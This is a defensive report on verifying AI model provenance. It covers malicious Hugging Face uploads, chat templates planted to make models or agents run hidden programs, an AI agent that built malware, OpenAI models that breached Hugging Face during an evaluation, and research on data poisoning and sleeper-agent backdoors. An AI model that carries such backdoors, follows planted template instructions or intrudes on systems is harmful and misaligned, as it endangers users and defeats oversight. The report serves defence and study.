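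These scanners search for malicious programs but don't establish whether a "Llama" model came from Meta. Uploaders can sign their changes, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

### What the terms disclaim

Hugging Face accepts little responsibility for what its users download. Its May 2026 terms of service, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, make users "solely responsible" for what they post and for anything that results from their use of the site, including their use of other people's content. According to ConductAtlas, the company can remove content at its sole discretion. It limits its liability to what the user paid in the previous 12 months, according to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*. If that summary is accurate, a vendor that downloaded a malicious model for free could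 expect to recover little or nothing.

Hugging Face can therefore remove a bad model but accepts no duty to its users to find one. This is understandable for a largely free service, since a hub that guaranteed every upload would have to charge for it or turn most uploaders away. But a vendor can't hold the hub accountable unless a law or a separate contract makes it responsible.

### The record in 2026

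Outside researchers found malicious uploads on Hugging Face several times in 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026), a Russian news article, describes an investigation by the firm Pluto Security. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by JFrog. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) describes the widest search, which was by Malspark, a security research project.

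| Who reported it, and when | What they found | Downloads | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, 7 May | One repository imitating an OpenAI release | Over 200,000 | After it had become one of the site's top trending repositories |
| Pluto Security, October | 31 repositories imitating small Qwen2 test models | Over 32,000 | After complaints, but 19 more appeared within days |
| JFrog, 24 November | 13 repositories from one account | No known victims | The same day |
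| Malspark, 27 November | Five models | 2,428 | By 29 November |

The download figures don't show how many computers the attackers reached, because one person can download a file many times and others may never open it. As KIberblick points out, Düzgün's title equates downloads with victims, although the text below it distinguishes between them.

The Pluto and JFrog cases involved programs that were bundled with a model and could run if the user's settings allowed it. The most popular of the Qwen2 imitations, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model and used the victim's machine to earn cryptocurrency for the attacker. The hub's automated checks missed it. Antipov reports that the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and did not detect what the bundled code would do.

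In JFrog's case, the attacker was an AI agent, and no one has identified who directed it. The agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and keys, then leaked its own keys by testing the model on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account posted a second fake, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The agent's mistake helped the investigators, but such attacks are evidently easy to repeat.

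### A model that changed after upload

Malspark's five models were all in GGUF, a format in which many compressed copies of models circulate. Two came from one account and contained a malicious Windows program, hidden in a part of the file that the software for running models never reads. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with a harmless chat template, a small program in the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. On 26 November it replaced the templates with ones that made the model prompt users to run the hidden program. The other three models, from a second account, had templates designed to make AI agents download and run a script.

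A developer who read one of the first account's templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. The file already contained the hidden program, but Düzgün warns that antivirus software does not detect it in its compressed form. A single check at download could therefore have missed the attack.

Hugging Face had a second opportunity to act, because it received the altered version and could compare it with the earlier one. It missed that opportunity even though it scans each change, and all five models were still online when Düzgün published the findings the next day. A developer could have avoided the new template by recording the first version's revision and hash and refusing any other version, as the bank's vendor should do. But this would not have removed the hidden program from the developer's computer.

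Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but it could not recall the copies people already had. On the same day, KIberblick found one of the malicious files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file without downloading the model because its hash matched one that Düzgün had published. Hubs could find exact copies in the same way if they shared the hashes of files they remove, but an attacker could avoid a match by changing a single character.

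The Pluto case shows some coordination between hubs, since Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope both removed accounts linked to the attacker. But a copy of the main fake was still available from another Hugging Face account when Antipov wrote.

### Five models in three million

Malspark scanned 3,273,389 public repositories, so the five malicious models amount to about one in 650,000. But *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Among those, the rate was about one in 45,000.

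The scan looked for poisoned templates and extra data after the weights, which are known hiding places. It could not have found a backdoor in the weights themselves. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a clean file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would survive. The Pluto and JFrog cases also involved different methods.

The result also covers only a single day. By 26 November, Hugging Face had taken down the OpenAI imitation, JFrog's 13 repositories and many of Pluto's. Malspark's count of five includes only what was still online, so it understates how many attackers uploaded during the year.

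Malspark's scan is better evidence that central checking is practical. If one project can search an entire hub for a known attack method, the hub can check every upload for it. Pillar Security described hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025, sixteen months before the scan, so Hugging Face had ample time to start looking for them.

Hubs also host more than models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported in December that attackers had used 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, small applications that a count of malicious models would not include, to promote fake video game cheats. At least one of the installers stole data.

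### The hub as a target

Relying on a hub for verification gives attackers a single target whose failure could affect everyone. In July 2026, AI agents stole credentials from Hugging Face and got into some of its internal databases, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI said its own unreleased models had caused the breach while it was evaluating their hacking abilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets.

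The agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset and exploiting weaknesses in the system that processed it. Any hub that opens files to check them takes a similar risk, so it needs to isolate those checks from the systems that hold its credentials.

If the intruders had altered a popular model, they might also have replaced its hash on the site, but they could not have forged a signature the maker created before uploading. OpenSSF's proposal to have the hub sign each model on arrival would weaken that protection, because an attacker who controlled the hub might be able to get valid signatures for altered files.

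### False confidence

Scanning can also make developers less careful. A developer who sees no warning may assume that the hub has vetted the model, even though the scanner may have failed, skipped a large file or looked for a different kind of attack.

A hub's other features can add to this impression. The imitation HiddenLayer found copied the model card of the genuine OpenAI release almost word for word. Once it was among the top trending repositories, the hub itself was promoting it to more people. A hub could reduce the danger by listing, beside each file, which scanners had examined it, how much of the file each one covered and what it checked for. It could also keep uploads from new accounts off the trending list until someone had checked who was behind them.

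Scanners can also raise false alarms. Hugging Face notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, and JFrog designed its scanner to reduce such errors. If a hub automatically blocked every suspicious file, it would block many harmless ones, and developers might learn to ignore its warnings.

### Who owns the hub

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). In August, TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition as neutrality concerns* (2026) had reported worries about the hub's neutrality.

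Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, describes the company as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. Once the sale closes, Hugging Face will be checking uploads from both its owner and its owner's rivals. Google, which owns Kaggle, is already in this position. Huang promises that Hugging Face will support models from every builder and won't require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. He also expects Nvidia to help improve the site's safety and model evaluation. But he doesn't describe any independent process for deciding which models to label or remove.

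Who owns a hub matters less for checks that anyone can repeat with the same result, such as recomputing a hash or verifying a signature. Removing a model often requires judgement, and Hugging Face has not always explained its decisions. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that could* that the company had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up others marketed in much the same way. It did not answer questions about the difference. Those models were not impostors or altered copies, but Hugging Face also decides what to do about impostors. Competitors will have more reason to distrust unexplained removals when the hub's owner also publishes models.

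### Audit reports for AI companies

Cloud companies already use outside auditors to reassure customers who cannot inspect their systems. An accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as limits on who can enter its data centres or change its software, and issues a SOC 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The cloud company can give the same report to all its customers instead of admitting an inspector from each one.

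Wickey Wang proposes a similar system for AI in Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*. Wang divides responsibility among model companies, firms that build products on their models, the enterprises that use those products, and the teams that implement them. Wang separates the implementation teams, which many enterprises would count as part of themselves, because developers often make risky choices without a security review. Each group would document the controls it owns and supply evidence whenever it hands work to the next. Model companies would have to produce the equivalent of a SOC 2 Type 2 report on how they develop and deploy models.

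Such a report could provide proof that a cloud host checked a model's files when loading them, which CoSAI's framework lacks. An auditor could sample the times the host loaded the model, compare the files' hashes with those the maker signed, and report any differences. A small customer, such as a credit union with forty staff, could then read the same evidence as a large bank.

Wang's proposal is one author's outline rather than a working standard, and it doesn't mention hashes or signatures. The duties it lists for model companies include training data governance, safety and handling vulnerabilities. An auditor could follow that list without checking whether anyone had altered the weights. A SOC 2 report is similarly limited, because the company describes the system the auditor will examine and can leave out parts of its business. A bank would need to read the report's scope before relying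 on it.

Hugging Face illustrates the limits of these reports. Its *Hub documentation* describes the company as SOC 2 Type 2 certified. The certification covers the company's own security controls, not the models that other people upload, and the July breach shows that a company with audited controls can still have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

Auditors also have weaknesses when verifying provenance. The company under audit usually chooses and pays them. They examine samples, normally after training has finished, so they can confirm that a company kept consistent records but may not notice a false entry that fits with the rest. Audits also cost money, and a volunteer who compresses models and gives them away is unlikely to buy one, so auditors will seldom examine the part of the bank's supply chain with the weakest evidence.

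### The auditors due by the end of December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and are also to form internal safety teams, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

It is not yet clear whether these audits will cover model integrity. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Those standards will be useful for verification only if they require auditors to test who can alter the stored weights, whether the company signs its releases, and whether the models on its servers match the versions it advertises. An audit that examined only how a company tests for dangerous abilities would give the bank no evidence on these points.

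Even an audit with the right scope would cover only the six companies' own work, not the work of the third party that compressed the bank's model or the vendor that fine-tuned it.

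## What a signature, a scan or a test can show about a model file

A hub or an auditor can take over a check only if the check is possible. Anyone with the right information can tell whether a file has changed since its maker signed it. Establishing how the maker trained the model is much harder, and no known method reliably finds a well-hidden backdoor.

### How model signing works

The OpenSSF format turns a folder of model files into something that one signature can cover. The process has six steps.

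1. Hash the files. A program computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, including the small configuration files.

2. List the hashes. The program writes a manifest, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, pairs each file's path with its hash.

3. Sign the manifest. The signature covers the whole list and sits in a separate file, which means the maker doesn't have to alter or repackage the model.

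4. Tie the signature to an identity. The documentation for the signing library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, allows ordinary keys, certificates and hardware devices that hold keys. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in through an account such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a temporary key to that account.

5. Log the signature. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. The entry shows that the signer used the key while the certificate was valid. A maker can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't create.

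6. Verify before loading. The downloader recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the one it expected.

A careful verifier also rejects any file that the manifest doesn't list. Otherwise an attacker could leave the signed weights unchanged and add a malicious program beside them.

### Three attacks on the bank's vendor

Suppose an attacker breaks into the hub and edits the tokenizer of the model the vendor wants. If the attacker leaves the old signature in place, verification fails because the tokenizer's hash no longer matches the manifest. It also fails if the attacker signs the altered files again, because the new signature carries the wrong identity. But the attacker can instead delete the signature, which makes the model look like the many unsigned models on the hub. The vendor will catch this only if it knows that the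 maker signs its releases and refuses unsigned copies.

A look-alike repository is harder to catch. The person who imitated an OpenAI release on Hugging Face could have signed the fake with an ordinary Google account. The hashes would have matched, the signature would have been valid and the public log would have recorded it correctly. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore advise users to verify the producer's identity. The vendor has to get the expected identity from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the producer's own website, because an identity copied from the fake model card would match the fake's signature.

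Signing cannot detect training data that was poisoned before the maker signed the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that someone may tamper with data before or while the maker collects it, a human labeller may deliberately mislabel examples, or an automatic labeller may have a bug. The maker then trains a bad model and signs it in good faith. The vendor's checks all succeed because the files are exactly what the maker released.

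If someone later discovers the poisoning, the maker can identify the affected versions by hash, but finding models that others derived from them is much harder. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software linked the dataset to the models that depended on it, so nobody could list them all.

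### What SLSA adds

A model signature identifies who vouched for the files. SLSA is a scheme for recording how the files were made. Its build levels differ in how hard that record is to fake.

| Level | Requirement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how it built the file | The producer can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | An attacker may interfere while the build is running |
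| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys away from the build's own steps | The service, or the instructions it follows, may be bad |

For a model, the "build" is the training run. Besides the data, code, software and settings, Tan and colleagues want its record to include how the maker sampled from the datasets, the type of processor, the start and end times, and the hash of the finished model. Nobody can then use a clean model's record for a poisoned model, because the hash won't match.

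At the third level, such a record would expose a model that an employee had secretly trained elsewhere and uploaded as the official release. It wouldn't reveal a poisoned document inside an approved dataset, because it identifies the dataset but includes no check of its contents. Few buyers can ask for such a record today. *Signing ML Artifacts*, CoSAI's guide, says that future releases of the OpenSSF library are intended to support signed provenance records.

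### Why outsiders can't rebuild a model and compare

A record is only as trustworthy as whoever made it, so security engineers like an independent check. For ordinary software, they can use a reproducible build, in which an outsider rebuilds the program from the published source code and compares hashes. If an attacker added something on the maker's build server, the hashes will differ.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this can't work for a trained model, for the same reason that nobody can exactly repeat the vendor's fine-tuning. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Over millions of training steps, these differences give two honest runs different weights, so a mismatched hash doesn't prove tampering.

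They conclude that SLSA and similar schemes "relocate" the gap rather than close it, because the outsider has to trust whoever attested to the model's training instead of trusting the file.

The technical part of this argument may be too strong. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) made training repeatable across three types of Nvidia processor. They calculated at higher precision than the final model needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded which way the trainer had rounded when a number fell close to the boundary. An auditor who followed the same rounding decisions got identical weights. But their largest model, GPT-2, had 117 million weights, and the trainer had to plan for the audit from the start.

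Cost and secrecy are bigger obstacles. To repeat a large training run, an outsider would need the maker's data and perhaps many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even a perfect repetition would catch only some attacks. If the declared data were poisoned, the auditor would reproduce the poisoned model and the hashes would match.

As a compromise, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest repeating the steps that can be repeated, such as cleaning the data and compressing the finished model, and relying on signed records only for the training itself. They also mention checking whether a second run produces a statistically similar model. This check might reveal a large undeclared change, but a backdoored model can be almost indistinguishable from a clean one until it receives its trigger.

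### LiteLLM's two malicious releases

Cesarano and Monperrus write that the LiteLLM attackers of early 2026 used the project's legitimate build system, which can put valid signatures on malicious code. The companies involved describe the attack differently.

On 24 March, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), early evidence suggested that the attacker bypassed the official release process and uploaded the files directly. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token exposed through a compromised security scanner. After the attack, LiteLLM started signing its container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) and adopted PyPI's system for attesting to releases. LiteLLM hasn't said outright that the malicious files were unsigned, but given these accounts,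 they are very unlikely to have carried valid signatures from its build system.

A hash list alone would not have helped. StepSecurity, a security firm, found that the list inside the package included the malicious file with its correct hash. Whoever built the package had listed everything in it. A required attestation might have stopped the attack, since PyPI says attestations let users detect a release that didn't come through the usual process.

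On 21 October, the same project did suffer the kind of attack that Cesarano and Monperrus describe, when LiteLLM's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. The attackers used stolen tokens to push and approve the malicious packages, as Arghire (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. A user who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid, even though the software stole passwords and keys.

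LiteLLM has since replaced its stored signing key with temporary ones. Temporary keys protect against key theft, but an attacker who controls the release process can still use it to sign a bad release. This had already happened to TanStack, a set of widely used web development tools. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on 11 May. The attacker had contaminated stored files that a trusted build later used, then taken a temporary access token from the memory of the machine running the build. The malicious packages carried valid provenance. *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that the attack spread to packages from other companies, including the model provider Mistral AI, and that these also appeared to have valid SLSA provenance.

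All these cases involved ordinary software rather than model weights. But Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a single pipeline may both publish software packages and export models, so an attacker with the same stolen access could produce a signed, malicious model.

LiteLLM could also recover in a way that a model provider could not. After the March attack, it compared its earlier releases with their source code and published a list of those that matched. A model provider can compare its published weights with a stored copy, but it has no human-readable source that determines what the weights should be.

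A simpler precaution, which PyPI recommends, is to set installation tools to ignore packages less than about three days old. This would have protected many users from both LiteLLM attacks. PyPI says it removed the March versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes, although LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. The October version was available for 1 hour and 44 minutes, according to the times in Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. The bank's vendor could apply a similar delay to new model revisions. This would give others time to find malicious programs or altered templates, though a backdoor in the weights could go unnoticed for years.

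### How little poison it takes

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting a backdoor through training data takes a near-constant number of poisoned samples, rather than a fixed share of the dataset (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). Attackers had seemed to need a fixed share, which made the attack look difficult for the largest models because training datasets kept growing.

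The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers trained 72 models, varying the amount of clean data for the smaller sizes and repeating each arrangement three times with different random numbers.

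A hundred documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was about as vulnerable as the smallest, although it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The 250 documents made up roughly one in 620,000 of the largest model's training tokens.

This result weakens the protection that data records offer. A list of sources would show that the maker had used a certain copy of the public web, but not that 250 of its pages were poisoned. Placing such pages may also be cheap. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research by Carlini and colleagues that put the cost of a practical attack on web-scale datasets at $60.

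Gibberish, however, is fairly harmless and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not show that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models, or for more complicated behaviour such as approving loans for a particular group. Their attack also required the poisoned documents to remain in the training data, and a maker that filters its data well might remove documents that end in random tokens.

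### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Even a buyer who has the weights and examines them at length may be unable to find a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

One way to build a backdoor uses the same mathematics as model signing. The attacker adds a signature check to a model that sorts inputs into categories. With a secret key, the attacker can make tiny changes to any input so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. On other inputs, the model behaves like the clean original. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two differ, so if digital signatures are secure, no practical amount of testing will reveal the backdoor. Someone who can examine the model's internal structure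 might still notice the signature check.

Another construction would go undetected even in that examination. It applies to a simple type of model that starts from random numbers and learns how much weight to give each of them. The attacker uses unaltered data and the correct training procedure, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they conceal a backdoor. If a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is hard to solve, as the proof assumes, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even when the tester has the weights and all the training data.

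Tan and colleagues propose including in the training record a hash of the random seed, the number from which a program generates all its other random numbers. This would stop the maker from later claiming to have used a different seed. But a dishonest maker could still carry out this attack by choosing the bad numbers first and recording them accurately, so preventing it would require someone else to supply the randomness.

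The backdoor proven to withstand full inspection is for much simpler models than those now in commercial use, and there is no evidence that real attackers plant such backdoors. Removing a backdoor may also be easier than finding one. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can remove backdoors from some simple kinds of model without detecting them first. Still, the 2022 result rules out a general-purpose scanner that could certify any model as clean.

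### What detection tools find

Many real backdoors will be cruder than the ones in the proof, and researchers have made progress in finding them. Unlike the scanners on model hubs, a backdoor detector has to examine the weights or the model's behaviour.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no advance knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then searches those fragments for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and answers. When the planted behaviour was to produce a fixed sentence, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones.

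That is a miss rate of 12%. The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of accuracy, because the test included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The method also works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, so it may do worse on a backdoor that subtly changes loan decisions.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a large hub. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would raise more than 2,200 across the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Malspark searched. Someone would have to investigate each one, and the detector's output doesn't show what a suspicious pattern in the weights means.

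Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used a simple classifier, or probe, trained on a model's internal activity, to detect prompts that set off the planted behaviour. A randomly chosen triggering prompt had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. But the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that the way they did so might explain the strong signal. A probe also detects a backdoor only once somebody has used the trigger.

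The vendor's own tests mainly measure the model's quality on ordinary inputs. If the vendor runs the model on 3,000 randomly chosen past loan applications and finds no serious errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on similar applications is below about one in 1,000. These tests provide almost no evidence about whether the model responds to an attacker's trigger, such as an odd spelling of an employer's name, because the old applications almost certainly wouldn't contain it.

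The vendor also should not count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some of them to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

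### Repairing the chain after a model changes

Once someone compresses or fully fine-tunes a model, the maker's signature no longer matches the changed weights. The signature check is supposed to fail in this case, since it can't distinguish an honest change from an attack, but the bank's vendor loses its cryptographic link to the maker.

A signed derivation record can partly restore the link between a changed model and its original. It would contain the hash of the original model, the tool and settings that changed it, and the hash of the result. If the change was a repeatable compression, anyone with the inputs can check the record by redoing it. Most fine-tuning can't be checked this way, so anyone relying on the record has to trust whoever did the work.

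The vendor can avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and stores what the model learns in a small separate file called an adapter. The maker's signature on the original remains valid, and the vendor has to sign only the adapter. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the software must load the adapter with the exact base model it was trained for. The vendor's record should therefore include that model's hash. A malicious adapter can still introduce a backdoor. If the vendor later merges the adapter into the base weights to simplify the product, the maker's signature will not be valid for the merged weights.

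Existing record formats don't yet handle models with more than one parent. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that SLSA and in-toto, a related format, assume that a repeatable process turns one parent into one product. But developers can merge several models into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one. In both cases the new model has several parents, and its record needs to identify all of them.

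It's also unclear how to keep a model and its records together. ralphbean, a developer, has asked the model-signing project whether a model's signature should include the hashes of the other signed statements about it. Without those hashes, a hub or reseller could drop an unfavourable test report and the signature would still be valid. But including them would mean that nobody could add a later audit to the signed set without a new signature from the maker. In *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, ralphbean also traces how the records might travel with a model from its original training, through Hugging Face, to a corporate user.

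When records are missing, researchers can sometimes infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Training begins with random numbers, so two models trained from different random numbers have no particular correspondence between their internal units, while a model and its fine-tuned descendant still match closely. The test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measures this match, then shuffles one model's units many times to see how good a match chance would produce. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. A second version still works when someone has rearranged the weights to hide the connection.

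The evidence is weaker without access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models give the same outputs more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the test labelled as derived from another model were correctly labelled, and it identified 80% to 90% of all the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

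These tests could help the vendor confirm that its compressed copy descends from the model named on the card, or help a maker find unacknowledged copies of its work. They can't show that the copy hasn't been tampered with, because a copy with a backdoor added during compression still descends from the original and would pass.

### What secure hardware can attest

A trusted execution environment, the sealed area of a processor that can show a customer which model is running, could also make the training record depend less on the trainer's honesty. The processor would hash the code and data loaded into that area and run the training. It would then sign a statement linking those hashes to the hash of the result, using a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. A bank could check that a particular program had turned a particular dataset and base model into the model it was buying, without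 seeing the data or repeating the training.

This would address much of Cesarano and Monperrus's objection, because taking over the vendor's ordinary systems would no longer be enough to write a false record. They call the approach promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs, which use thousands of processors for weeks. But fine-tuning a small model for loan screening can fit on one machine, and Nvidia has sold processors with a suitable protected mode for several years. The vendor is therefore a better candidate for hardware attestation than the maker.

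The hardware attests only to what ran. If the old loan files contained poisoned examples, the hardware would still record their hash correctly and sign the result. The attestation also doesn't show whether the training code was sound, so somebody would still have to review the code and approve its hash.

The party with the most reason to cheat may also have physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the keys that Intel's protected environments use to sign attestations, and showed that the attack could also undermine attestations for Nvidia's processors. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as outside the scope of their protections. A cloud host or vendor could attach such a device to its own servers, although at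 considerable legal risk. The bank can reduce the danger by requiring the protected machine to be in a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result.

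## What the law assigns to each party

Signatures, training records and hardware attestations help the bank only if firms upstream produce them, and most firms that do so act voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the broadest attempt to make some of this work compulsory. It assigns duties to model providers, application providers and customers, but most of these concern documentation rather than model files, and no article expressly requires anyone to sign a model or check its signature.

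Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, even free of charge. A "deployer" uses a system in its work, so the bank is a deployer and its vendor is the provider of a system. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used to assess whether a person is creditworthy.

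| Articles | Who has the duty | What they must do | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Document the model and publish a summary of its training data | Documentation, with some provenance |
| 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Protect the model against attack | Integrity, mainly before release |
| 10 to 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Record where data came from, describe bought-in models, build in logging | Provenance and documentation |
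| 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Guard against poisoning and tampering | Integrity |
| 23 and 24 | Importers and distributors | Check that the required paperwork exists | Documentation |
| 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give | Whatever the agreement covers |
| 26 and 27 | Customers | Follow instructions, monitor the system, keep logs, assess its effect on people | Use of the system |

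### What model providers owe

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires model providers to produce two sets of documents. One covers training, testing and evaluation, and the provider gives it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The other is for firms that want to build on the model. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, it must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those firms to meet their own duties under the Act.

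Annex XII sets the minimum contents of the documents for application providers. The list, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, means of distribution and licence, as well as the type and provenance of the training data. "Provenance" here means where the data came from, and a fairly general description may be enough. The annex does not require a hash or a signature, so an application provider could have all the required documents and still be unable to tell whether the file it downloaded is the model they describe.

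Many open-weight providers don't have to document their models for builders, because free and open-source releases are exempt from that duty (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Decoded*, 2024). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, and that the most capable models never qualify. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of their training content and have a copyright policy. For the maker of the bank's original model, that summary might be the only provenance record the law requires.

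Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give the models and their physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity requirement is the strongest integrity duty on model providers, since it should make it harder for an intruder to alter the weights before release. But it does not expressly require providers to give downloaders a way to check their copies.

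### When a modified model gets a new provider

Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model under the Act if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, and that a firm above it has to document only its modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that if the firm does not know how much computing the original took, the guidelines provide fallback thresholds of one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other.

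The bank's vendor would be nowhere near the threshold. A common estimate of training computing is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Since fine-tuning leaves the number of weights unchanged, the vendor would have to train on another 5 trillion tokens to reach one-third. Training three times on 100,000 loan files of 1,000 tokens each would use 300 million tokens, or about 1/17,000 of the threshold. The third party that compressed the model probably did no training.

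Cursor, which built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, is at the other extreme. Cursor says about a quarter of the total computing went into the base model, so its own training took about three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is probably the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's template for the public training summary has a field for the models that a modified model came from, so Cursor's customers should have been able to find Kimi K2.5 named there instead of having to discover it themselves.

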